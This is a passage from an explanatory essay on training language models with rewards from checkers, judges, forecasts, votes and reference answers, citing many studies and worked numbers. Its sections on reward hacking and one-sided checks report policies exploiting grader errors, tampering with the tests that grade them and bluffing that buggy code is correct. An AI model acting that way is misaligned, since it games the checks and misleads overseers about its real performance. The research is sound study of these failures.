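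GPT-5 designed plates with 384 wells. Each plate held four copies of 78 different mixtures, plus controls. A program checked that the robots could carry out the design. The robots then mixed the ingredients, usually left the reactions for 20 hours and measured their brightness. The results went back to GPT-5, which analysed them, wrote notes and designed the next round. Over six rounds in six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 reaction mixtures on 580 plates for the whole project, with the last three rounds taking two months.

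The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best published recipe, and had a 27 percent higher yield. At the published recipe's prices, the ingredients of one small reaction cost about 3 cents. The project's roughly 150,000 measurements would therefore have used about $5,000 of ingredients, not counting plates, machines and staff.

Feedback from the measurements doesn't explain the whole improvement. Before the third-to-last round, the researchers gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper with the previous record. They also improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. Because they compared their results with the other group's published figures, differences between the two laboratories may account for some of the gap.

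### Noise and proxies

A proof checker returns the same verdict every time, but copies of the same reaction give different readings. In the early plates, copies of one mixture varied by more than 40 percent. GPT-5's notes described this problem, and the staff changed several stock solutions so the robots could measure them more accurately. Typical variation fell to 17 percent, which gives the average of four copies a standard error of about 8.5 percent.

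That is still a lot when a developer picks the best of thousands. If all 7,809 mixtures in the last round had been equally good, luck would still have put the highest reading roughly 30 percent above the average. Smith and colleagues therefore retested promising mixtures. A developer who rewarded a policy for single readings would often reward luck, and would need more copies or more rounds to average it out.

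Repeating a measurement doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. The small wells are a proxy for the 2-millilitre tubes that the earlier group had used, where the reactions get more oxygen and usually yield more. Of the six mixtures that Smith and colleagues list as their best, the cheapest per gram in tubes had the lowest yield in the wells, and the one with the highest yield in the wells came fifth in tubes. Ranking six good mixtures is a hard test for the proxy, but a search that relied only on the wells could have missed the mixture that was cheapest in tubes.

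The green protein is also a proxy. The researchers used one of their mixtures to make 12 other proteins, and it produced only six in amounts a standard laboratory method could detect. A more sensitive test detected nine.

In the first three rounds, another language model, acting as a senior scientist, scored GPT-5's designs before the laboratory ran them. The best mixtures came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, and costs kept falling in two later rounds without such scores. Smith and colleagues say they couldn't establish whether the scores helped. The laboratory test, however, clearly showed the failure of one plate, which made no protein because a unit error had left only two sugars in every well.

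### Scoring a forecast

The developer can check a forecast by waiting for the outcome instead of running an experiment. But a probability is hard to grade from one event. If a forecaster gives rain a 70 percent chance and it stays dry, the forecast may still have been good.

The usual answer is the Brier score, which dates from 1950. If p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

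(p − y)²

Lower is better. Someone who always forecasts 50 percent gets 0.25 every time. If the true chance is q, the average score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only when p equals q. A forecaster therefore does best on average by reporting the true chance, or what she believes it to be. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. When the true chance is 70 percent, the average penalty is 0.21 for a forecast of 70 percent and 0.25 for a forecast of 90 percent.

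The squaring matters because if the penalty were just the distance between p and y, the average penalty at a true chance of 70 percent would be 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest when p is 100 percent.

An honest forecaster beats an overconfident one only on average. On 70 percent of such questions the event happens, and the overconfident forecaster scores better by 0.08. On the other 30 percent he scores worse by 0.32. The mean difference is 0.04 in the honest forecaster's favour, with a standard deviation of 0.18, so it takes about 84 independent questions before the mean is two standard errors from zero. Eighty-four questions about the same election provide much less information, since one surprise would decide many of them.

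Open-ended questions need a small change to the scoring rule. If a model had to name the winner of a prize and was scored only on its confidence, it could name an absurd candidate, give a probability of zero and get a perfect score. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses a reward of −(1 − p)² for a right answer and −1 − p² for a wrong one, where p is the model's stated probability that its answer is right. The average reward is highest when p matches the true chance, and it then equals p² − 1, so the model does best by naming the most likely answer and reporting its true chance.

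### Training on resolved questions

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used the negative Brier score as a reward in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. They took 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, where people bet on events, and later added 100,000 program-generated questions. For each question, a 14-billion-parameter model received news headlines from before a chosen date and gave a probability. They tested it on 1,265 later questions.

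| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 |
| The trained model, combining seven forecasts | 0.190 |
| Polymarket's prices at the time | 0.151 |

Training closed about 40 percent of the gap between the original model and the market. The trained model beat o1, a much larger model that was among the best of its day. It was also better calibrated, meaning that events it gave a 70 percent chance happened closer to 70 percent of the time. In a simulation with one small bet on every question, it earned $52 and o1 earned $39. The market still scored better overall, but a forecaster can profit against a more accurate market if its forecasts reflect information that the price doesn't.

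A proper score can stop favoring honest forecasts once the training algorithm rescales it. GRPO, a common algorithm for RLVR, compares several answers to the same question and divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. Suppose a policy gives two forecasts, 70 and 90 percent, for an event whose true chance is 70 percent. The 90 percent forecast scores 0.08 better if the event happens and 0.32 worse if it doesn't. After the division, the better forecast gets +1 and the worse one −1 in both cases. The 90 percent forecast then gets the higher reward 70 percent of the time, and its losses are no larger than its gains, so training pushes the policy toward overconfidence.

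Turtel and colleagues saw this with standard GRPO, where 39.3 percent of forecasts were below 10 percent or above 90 percent, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9 percent, although some of the output became gibberish. RiVER also discards the size of the differences, but this helps because the size of a contest score depends mostly on the test case. In forecasting, the size of the Brier penalty is what discourages overconfidence.

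Even a training algorithm that works properly will reinforce some lucky forecasts. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) points out that a lucky guess can be right and a well-supported forecast wrong, so rewarding outcomes may encourage shortcuts. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu et al. (2026) add that a reward for one outcome can teach a model to produce reasoning that merely rationalises that outcome. A developer could instead reward forecasts for being close to the market's price, which gives a faster and steadier signal but also teaches the model the market's mistakes.

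### Leaked outcomes

To avoid waiting for outcomes, developers mostly train on questions whose answers they already know. But if the model's pretraining data included an article about the result, training rewards the model for recalling the answer rather than predicting it. Similarly, a coding model was rewarded for recalling the parameter name that a hidden test required.

Answers can leak in subtle ways. If a developer collects resolved questions in June, a question about whether a minister will resign by December can be among them only if the minister has already resigned, so its answer is always yes. Turtel and colleagues avoided this by testing only on questions whose original closing date had passed. They also made sure that every test forecast came after the last training question had resolved, and used another model to look for misdated news stories. In training, they showed the model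 each question only once, in chronological order, because on a second pass it would already have learned what happened.

*FutureWorld* (2026) removes the problem by asking about events that haven't happened yet, so their outcomes can't leak. An agent searches for evidence and gives a probability, then receives its reward when the question resolves. After eight consecutive days of training, the researchers tested each day's version on the same 500 questions and found that forecasts had improved. But the developer has to wait for each outcome, and a model would be obsolete long before a forecast about the next decade resolved, so this kind of training suits questions that resolve within days.

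### Research ideas before and after a test

When a test is slow or expensive, people often rate a proposal on how promising it looks. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) measured how far such ratings can be trusted. In an earlier experiment, experts rated ideas for research on language models, some from human researchers and some from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The experts didn't know who had written each idea, and they rated the system's ideas higher.

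For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one idea, chosen at random within their preferred topics. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from the model. The researchers could adjust details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Each spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews. All scores are out of 10.

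| Quality | Human ideas, before and after | Model's ideas, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell by 1.0 to 2.0 points. Scores for the human ideas barely changed, except the overall score, which fell by 0.6. The difference between the two declines was statistically significant on all four measures. After the experiments, the model's ideas scored lower than the human ones on every measure, but none of those differences was significant when the analysis used one average score per idea. The study is therefore good evidence that the model's early lead was illusory, but weak evidence that its ideas were worse than the human ones.

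Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work. One wrote "This is pretty hard to predict" and then judged the idea as if the experiments would succeed. Afterwards, reviewers could see whether the method had beaten simpler ones, and they noticed missing comparisons and high costs that nobody had mentioned earlier. In six projects, the researchers used automatic evaluation instead of the ambitious studies with human participants that the model had proposed. Leaving those six out didn't change the conclusions.

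Early scores were also a poor guide to which ideas would do well. The correlation between an idea's early and later overall scores was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for the model's. With so few ideas, either figure could be off by 0.4 or more, so a moderate correlation is still possible.

Reviewers had rated the model's ideas as more novel, so a simple preference for the familiar doesn't explain this failure. They seem to have rewarded proposals that sounded original and effective. A policy trained on such ratings would get better at writing proposals that sound that way, whether or not its ideas worked.

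The ideas were all about ways of prompting language models, and newer systems may write better ones. The final scores were still people's opinions, though by then the reviewers had results to judge. Testing one idea took up to three months and cost about $2,700 in pay alone, at $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus. Few developers could afford that for every output of a model in training.

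## What training can gain from an independent verdict

Even a perfect, free test can score only what the policy proposes, which depends on the policy's prior. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, as in the earlier handshake proof example, only about one in 157 batches of 64 samples contains a success. In the other 156, every sample gets the same reward, so GRPO does not change the policy.

A success has a large effect when it appears, because GRPO's rescaling gives the one success an advantage of 7.9 and each of the 63 failures −0.13. The difficulty is getting a batch that contains a success. In a simplified setting, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) found that the success of RLVR depends on whether the original model already gives the desired behaviour enough probability. As *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize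 Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out, the problems that most need new reasoning are therefore the ones that provide no signal. It proposes a curriculum in which the policy works up from easier problems to hard ones.

Practice on easier problems can help with long ones because a long solution fails if any step fails. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the policy gets each one right 63 percent of the time. It gets all 20 right about once in 10,000 attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises the rate to 90 percent per step, the policy solves the long problem 12 percent of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls the exponential decline in success as steps are added the multiplicative barrier, and argues that models overcome it by getting better at what they can already do. Such practice helps less when a solution depends on one unfamiliar idea, as the handshake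 proof does.

### New abilities or sharper old ones

Researchers have disputed since 2025 whether RLVR adds abilities or only sharpens existing ones. Most of the evidence is about pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, its probability of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

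Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the original models caught up and then overtook them. Given 128 attempts per problem on the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percent more problems before training than after. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent during training, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

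Training can raise average pass@1 while lowering average pass@256. Suppose it raises the success rate on an easy problem from 10 to 90 percent and lowers it on a hard one from 1 percent to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 5.5 to 45 percent. With 256 attempts, however, the original model nearly always solves the easy problem and solves the hard one 92 percent of the time, while the trained model solves only the easy one. Average pass@256 therefore falls from 96 to 50 percent.

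With so many attempts, a model might reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems that the models had solved. The original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model had at least one for 23 of its 25. The same crossover appeared in programming, where it is almost impossible to guess a program that passes every test.

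Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably but doesn't give it new ones. They also measured perplexity on two competition problems and found that the trained model's answers were about as predictable to the original model as the most predictable of the original model's own answers. Two problems are very little evidence, but the result fits how the algorithm works. A common correct solution turns up in more batches than a rare one, so it is rewarded more often and becomes even more common. Training can therefore make a model more conventional even when the checker has no preference for familiar solutions.

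In the same study, by contrast, training a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions raised pass@k at every k, presumably because the solutions came from outside the trained model's own distribution. But this requires a stronger model that can already solve the problems.

### What counts as a new ability

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines capability expansion as solving a problem that the original model could not solve with any number of attempts. Almost nothing would qualify, because a language model gives every possible text a probability above zero. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that standard training can't reach outputs whose probability starts at exactly zero, but that the practical limit depends on the model, the task and the length of training. The practical question is therefore how many attempts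 a solution takes. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) is only 2.5 percent, so a solution that the original model could eventually produce usually can't be distinguished in that many attempts from one that it could never produce.

The survey reports that a model trained for much longer than usual, in a project called ProRL, kept improving on some difficult programming tasks and on some tasks unlike its training problems, but levelled off on others.

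Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling pass@256 is weak evidence about whether a model has learned anything new. If a policy solves a problem once in eight samples, its estimated success rate is 1 in 8, and at that rate at least one of 256 attempts is practically certain to succeed. More training on the problem can't raise its pass@256, but can still eliminate rare solutions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics for 20 epochs. Between the fifth epoch and the last, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

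They also followed individual problems and found that some the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but the policy lost the ability to solve a larger number. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight samples, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. Because all eight samples were wrong, the updates could only work by making wrong answers less likely. GRPO, which compares samples within a group, would have produced no update.

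The original model may already have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems. If it solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average, it has a 60 percent chance of failing 256 times in a row. Chen and colleagues' estimate can also be too high. If the true success rate is 1 in 10,000 and one of the eight samples happens to succeed, the model is still far from solving the problem reliably, and that sample is among the most valuable in the run.

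The experiments mostly use small models, so they don't establish what the largest developers' training can do. On the present evidence, ordinary RLVR mainly makes existing solutions more reliable, occasionally lets the model reach a new one and often loses rare ones. Losing rare solutions matters most to developers who can check outputs in use, because they can draw hundreds of samples and keep one that passes. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting how many problems the original model solved but the trained model didn't, because a higher pass@1 can hide these losses.

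### Rewards that carry no information

A higher score after training doesn't prove that the checker's verdicts caused the gain. In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared to 29.1 with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gain largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

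Random rewards should cancel out, because good and bad outputs are equally likely to get a high reward. Shao and colleagues suspected that clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can change a token's probability, prevents this. If the limit is a 20 percent increase, a token at 1 percent can rise only to 1.2 percent, while a token at 90 percent can rise to 100 percent without reaching the limit. Clipping would then favour what the model already tends to write, which for this Qwen model includes reasoning in the style of computer code.

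Other researchers blamed contamination. When given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model reproduced the rest for 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third group argued that clipping has too weak an effect to explain the gains from random rewards, and that stronger models improve because fewer of their randomly rewarded answers are wrong.

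Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested these explanations on successive versions of OLMo-2 saved during pretraining. They generated new arithmetic problems so the model couldn't have memorised the answers. They also proved that rewards assigned by independent coin tosses carry no information about which answers are correct.

| Version of OLMo-2 | Mean gain with correct rewards | Mean gain with random rewards |
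|---|---|---|
| Early in pretraining | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Late in pretraining | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Start of mid-training, on curated data | Large | 26.8 points |

Four of the eight runs account for most of the last random-reward figure, rising from 13.5 percent accuracy to between 59 and 77.5 percent. That figure also isn't typical of mid-training. Across 12 versions from that stage, the mean change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three gained more than 10.

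In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained two versions of a model on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the earlier version had written the answers, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later version gained 4.5. Both were rewarded by chance for the same number of wrong answers, so that number can't explain the difference. Mao and colleagues propose that the later version had abilities it wasn't yet using, and that almost any training on the task could bring them out.

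Some of the most striking figures are the best of many runs. One version rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent after random-reward training on prompts that contained a mathematics instruction followed by meaningless tokens, but this was the best of 32 runs. Picking the best run by its score requires the answer key, even if the answer key wasn't used in training, so the averages are a fairer measure of what random rewards do.

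More than one of these explanations could be true, since contamination could explain Qwen's gain on MATH-500 even though it can't explain OLMo's gain on new problems. Developers can estimate how much correct verdicts add by running the same training with random rewards and comparing the results. By this comparison, correct verdicts account for about 8 of the 29 points Qwen gained, but about 75 of the 79.5 points OLMo gained late in pretraining. Most RLVR studies train Qwen models, so some of the gains credited to a checker may have needed only practice.

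### What errors do to the signal

Suppose a checker makes mistakes, but its true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are the same for every kind of output. Let m be 1 for a good output and 0 for a bad one. The expected reward is then

E[reward] = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · m

The first term is the same for every output, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average. This leaves merit multiplied by the Youden index, J = TPR − FPR. As long as J is positive, the errors shrink the signal but don't change its direction. If J is zero, the policy learns nothing, and if J is negative, training pushes the policy toward wrong outputs.

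With a KL penalty, a smaller signal also changes where training ends. The factor exp(m/β) becomes exp(J·m/β), as if the developer had raised β to β/J. With a perfect checker and β = 0.1, the handshake proof ended up 734 times as likely as the faulty induction proof. If the checker passes 70 percent of good proofs and 40 percent of bad ones, J is 0.3, and the faulty proof is still 1.5 times as likely as the handshake proof at the optimum, so longer training wouldn't help.

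Experiments broadly agree with the formula. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40 percent of questions, which gives a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 percent when no rewards were reversed. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30 percent of the rewards were reversed, which the formula doesn't predict. In another experiment, false passes did more damage than false rejections at the same J.

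The result changes if the error rates depend on familiarity, because the first term no longer cancels. The judge in the earlier four-cell example passes 30 percent of familiar wrong outputs and 5 percent of unusual wrong ones. A perfect checker would leave the policy unchanged on a batch of 64 wrong outputs, half of each kind. This judge would pass 17.5 percent of the batch on average, so familiar wrong outputs would score 12.5 percentage points above the mean and unusual ones 12.5 points below it.

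If the right answer is unusual and appears once in 10,000 attempts, about 156 such batches will come before it. Each batch pushes the policy toward familiar mistakes and may make the right answer rarer. The judge passes the right answer 60 percent of the time, twice as often as a familiar wrong one, so it would have trained the policy correctly if that answer had appeared sooner.

Errors in an answer key can have a similar effect. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which the errors in the key came from the model's own mistakes. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10 percent of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was, and the model's scores over several attempts fell below its starting level. A correction designed for random errors failed even when the researchers gave it the true error rates.

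### When a cheap judge is good enough

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion about imperfect judges in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained small Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions, using a different language model as the judge in each run. They measured how well each judge agreed with three expensive reference models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, then had the reference models score the trained models.

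Models trained with Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model, as the judge scored on average within 1 point of those trained with the best judge in each comparison. Grading with Gemma cost 98.8 percent less than grading with the reference judges. Models trained with an even cheaper judge were 2.7 points behind on average, but 6.2 points behind on one set of medical questions, where they achieved less than half of the possible improvement.

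Agreement with the references was a poor guide to which judge would train the best model. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F₁ of about 0.76 (F₁ combines the share of a judge's passes that are right with the share of good outputs it passes). Qwen3 8B improved when trained with Gemma as its judge, but ended below its starting level when it judged itself. The weakest judge, with an F₁ of 0.54, also left a 1.7-billion-parameter model worse than before training.

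One possible reason, based on the derivation, is that F₁ counts errors without regard to which outputs they favour. A policy that judges its own outputs probably accepts the mistakes it is most likely to make, while a different model's errors may be closer to random. Plesner and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they warn that their comparisons don't isolate a cause.

The reference judges may also share some biases with the cheap ones, in which case a trained model could score well by appealing to those biases. Two experts checked 50 of Claude's verdicts and found no errors, but that is consistent with an error rate of up to 6 percent. The study supports trying a cheap judge before paying for an expensive one, but it doesn't show that a judge's errors are harmless.

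### Reward hacking as a search for errors

Gupta and Joshi resolve much of the conflict in the evidence by asking whether the policy can learn to cause an error. Random errors mostly slow learning. The policy can't trigger errors tied to particular problems, and these cause gradual or limited harm. For instance, leaky tests for short Python exercises raised the training reward by about 8 points but hardly changed performance on new problems. If the policy can trigger false passes at will, its real performance may stall or collapse.

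Reward hacking can happen without any intention to cheat. The policy tries many outputs, the oracle passes some wrong ones, and training makes whatever those wrong outputs have in common more likely. Reinforcement learning therefore selects for the oracle's errors as well as for good outputs.

An error too rare to matter in a test can still come to dominate in training. Suppose 1 in 1,000 outputs contains a feature that always earns a pass. If the policy solves a problem honestly 20 percent of the time, only 1 pass in 201 is false, but if it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, 10 passes in 11 are false. The penalised objective raises the probability of every passing output by the same factor, so these proportions persist at the optimum. Since the same feature works on every problem, the policy can then apply what it learns on hard problems to easy ones. This fits Gupta and Joshi's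 finding that policies able to alter their own evaluator hack it most readily when honest rewards are scarce.

Hacking doesn't always develop, and its frequency varies widely. In experiments that Gupta and Joshi review, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems graded by a language-model judge collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty answers. When eight models could tamper with the tests that graded them, two learned to do so, and their real performance stopped improving. Researchers first fine-tuned six models on examples, only 1.2 percent of which contained hacking, and two of the six later collapsed. In an audit of 13 leading models on tasks graded by scripts, the share of results that exploited the grader ranged from 0 to 22.3 percent.

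Errors in a checker can severely damage training. In one controlled experiment, an error planted in the checker reduced the model's accuracy from 85.6 to 0.6 percent. The model did not exploit a similar error that gave a false pass only half the time, because doing so earned too little reward compared with solving the problem. In another experiment, a small coding model ended up hacking its evaluator in 99.9 percent of attempts and solving 1.2 percent of the problems, though its reward alone would have made the run look like a success.

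Developers can repair the oracle, but the policy may find other faults. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that researchers retrained on known exploits. False passes during training fell from an average of 655 to 42, and the collapses stopped, but a new search found exploits that worked 9 to 31 percent of the time. When a trusted oracle was used for one step in ten, learning was delayed rather than stalled, but preventing a collapse required using it for one step in two. A few trusted verdicts are most useful for monitoring. If the training reward rises while a trusted score on the same outputs doesn't, the policy is probably exploiting an error.

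### When one answer escapes the check

Bottman and Oblomkov studied a reward that allows false passes by design. They asked a model whether a Python function was correct. If it answered "buggy", it had to give an input on which the function failed, and it earned r if a program confirmed the failure. If it answered "correct", it earned b without any check, because passing tests can't prove a program correct. The model therefore always earned b for calling a buggy function correct.

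If the model finds a working counterexample with probability p, trying to find one earns pr on average. An honest attempt therefore pays better than a bluff when

p · r / b > 1

One of Bottman and Oblomkov's coding models succeeded in 73.5 percent of its attempts, so r had to be more than 1.36 times b. They tested the rule on programs, on logic puzzles and on mathematics problems where the model could answer "I don't know". In seven sets of experiments, most runs with ratios well below 1 ended in near-total bluffing, or in near-total abstention on the mathematics problems, but no run with a ratio above 1 did.

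Some runs that started with a ratio just below 1 recovered because the checker gave the model a reason to improve its evidence. On one set of logic puzzles, the model began with valid evidence in 77 percent of its attempts. The checker rewarded only valid evidence, and the rate rose to about 87 percent. At a starting ratio of 0.95, this was enough to raise the ratio above 1, and all four runs recovered after an early fall. Bottman and Oblomkov then replaced the checker with a lottery that gave the same average reward at the start but no reason to improve the evidence. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed, while the model stayed honest in five of the checked runs.

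Rewarding counterexamples much more heavily isn't a good solution. After training with a reward ratio of 3, the two coding models accepted only 45 and 52 percent of correct programs, down from 80 and 74 percent before training. It worked better to start with a large reward for counterexamples and reduce it once the model had improved.

Training had taught the collapsed models to give the answer that was rewarded, but they could still tell the cases apart. A simple classifier, fitted before training to read the logic models' internal activations, could still distinguish puzzles whose goal followed from the rules from those whose goal didn't.

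### Learning only from rejections

Xu and colleagues' method for one-sided checks avoids rewarding false passes by giving no reward for passing. It makes each rejected output less likely, but pushes less strongly once that output is already less likely than under the reference model. It also multiplies each update by the share of outputs in the group that passed, so a group with no passes has no effect.

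Training a policy by suppressing its failures can preserve rare solutions. Suppose a policy gives wrong programs a total probability of 90 percent, a common correct program 9 percent and a rare correct one 1 percent. If training cuts the wrong programs to 50 percent and the correct ones share the freed probability in proportion to their original probabilities, they rise to 45 and 5 percent. The rare program is still a ninth as likely as the common one. Rewarding sampled successes instead would usually shift this ratio further towards the common program.

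Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with public tests and counted the problems it really solved.

| Benchmark and training | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, before training | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| CodeContests, GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| CodeContests, rejections only | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |
| LiveCodeBench, before training | 26.0% | 34.4% | 42.3% |
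| LiveCodeBench, GRPO | 29.4% | 36.2% | 41.7% |
| LiveCodeBench, rejections only | 25.3% | 39.6% | 50.9% |

The 16-point gain at 512 attempts on CodeContests is some of the best evidence that training can bring new solutions within practical reach. It may be somewhat inflated, since a wrong program is also more likely to pass the final tests when there are 512 attempts. GRPO's fall below the original model is weaker evidence about RLVR in general, because its training here rewarded false passes.

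The better method depends on how people will use the model. If it gets one attempt, GRPO is clearly ahead. If a reliable checker can pick out a success from hundreds of attempts, training on rejections is better. It would lose some of that advantage if only the public tests were available to choose a program, because the chosen program could pass those tests and still be wrong.

Rejections have to be plentiful as well as reliable. When Qwen3-8B searched for errors in its own answers on OlympiadBench, it caught only 8.8 percent of the wrong ones. On the same benchmark, GRPO did slightly better than training on rejections, scoring 77.0 percent against 76.5 percent with 16 attempts. *AGPO* (2026) describes learning from failures as pruning, which works only if the original model already tends strongly toward correct solutions.

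It is still unclear what to do with groups in which every sample fails. Xu and colleagues got better results by ignoring these groups than by giving every group equal weight, while Chen and colleagues raised pass@256 by training only on them. The two teams used different tasks and update rules, so their results don't directly conflict. Suppressing failures could in principle help the policy find the solution that appears once in 10,000 attempts. If the policy stopped making the mistakes that make up 90 percent of its attempts, and the freed probability were spread proportionally over everything else, the solution would appear once in 1,000 attempts. A batch of 64 would then contain it 6 percent of the time.

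## Rewards for tasks that have no answer key

A summary, a piece of medical advice or a short story has no answer key, and no test suite can settle whether it is good. Many questions in science and law have a known answer, but people can word it in too many ways for a fixed rule to recognise them all. Developers who want to train on such tasks need another source for the reward, and the one that needs the fewest extra resources is the model being trained.

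### Majority vote and confidence

In majority-vote training, the policy answers the same question many times. The most common final answer becomes the label, and each output gets a reward of 1 if it ends in that answer and 0 otherwise. Gupta and Joshi report that this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 12.9 to 40.2 percent without an answer key.

The vote helps when the right answer is already the most common one. The right answer can be the most common even if most outputs are wrong, because mistakes often lead to many different numbers while correct derivations agree. But if the policy gives one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time and the right answer 35 percent, the wrong answer almost always wins the vote when there are enough samples. At β = 0.1, the penalised objective then raises the odds of that wrong answer relative to the right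 one from 8:7 to about 25,000:1.

The reward therefore measures how typical the final answer is, rather than the whole text. A response gets full marks for reaching the usual answer, even by an unusual derivation, and nothing for reaching an unusual answer, even if it is correct. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, the majority answer was wrong on 26 percent of MATH-500 problems and 73 percent of AIME 2024 problems.

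Most rewards can be right even when most labels are wrong. At the start of training in the study with the AIME gain, only 37 percent of the labels were correct, but 92 percent of the rewards were. Suppose that among ten outputs, three give the wrong answer 15 and seven give seven other wrong answers. The label is the most common answer, 15, so three outputs wrongly get a reward of 1 and seven correctly get 0. Seventy percent of the rewards are right, but every output that training reinforces is wrong.

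Confidence rewards don't use a vote. One version, self-certainty, scores an output by how far the model's next-token probabilities are from an even spread over its vocabulary. This comes even closer than voting to rewarding typicality directly. The score tends to fall for correct but unfamiliar steps but not for confident mistakes.

Such rewards produce gains mostly when the training set is small or when the model trains on the test problems themselves. Gupta and Joshi report that on large training sets, every such reward in one study eventually led to collapse, within about 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80 to 48 percent in 260 steps while the average reward kept rising. A policy can make the vote unanimous by always giving the same answer, right or wrong. Across three models in another study, pass@1 stayed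 flat or rose, even though the models lost the ability to solve 21.6 percent of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7 percent.

A little outside evidence makes a large difference. One group rewarded the majority answer only if a Lean proof confirmed it, and reached an average score of 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for training with the true answers. Only 84.5 percent of the confirmed answers were right. A model had to translate each answer into Lean first, and the kernel can't detect mistranslations. Another group prevented collapse by obtaining true labels for a deliberately chosen 20 percent of the problems, while labels for a random 20 percent didn't prevent it.

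### The probability of a reference answer

If the training data contains a reference answer, a developer can ask how likely the policy is to write it. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, derive this reward from ordinary RLVR. The policy writes some reasoning z and then an answer, and a strict checker gives 1 if the answer is exactly the reference answer y\* and 0 otherwise. For a given z, the average reward is the probability that the policy goes on to write y\*. Their method, VeriFree, uses that probability as the reward:

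r(z) = π(y\* | x, z)

The training system puts the reference answer after the policy's reasoning and uses the probability the policy assigns to that answer as the reward. This requires no rules for comparing answers and no second model. If only one string is correct, the reward has the same expected value as the strict checker's, but it is less noisy because it doesn't depend on which answer the policy sampled.

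But most answers have more than one correct wording. Suppose a medical question has the reference answer "heart attack", whose technical term is "myocardial infarction". The table compares two pieces of reasoning, using invented probabilities.

| | Precise reasoning | Vague reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| What the policy would write next | "myocardial infarction" 90%, "heart attack" 6% | "heart failure" 55%, "heart attack" 30% |
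| Chance of a correct answer | 96% | 30% |
| Probability of the reference answer | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Average probability of its two words | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Logarithm of its probability | −2.8 | −1.2 |

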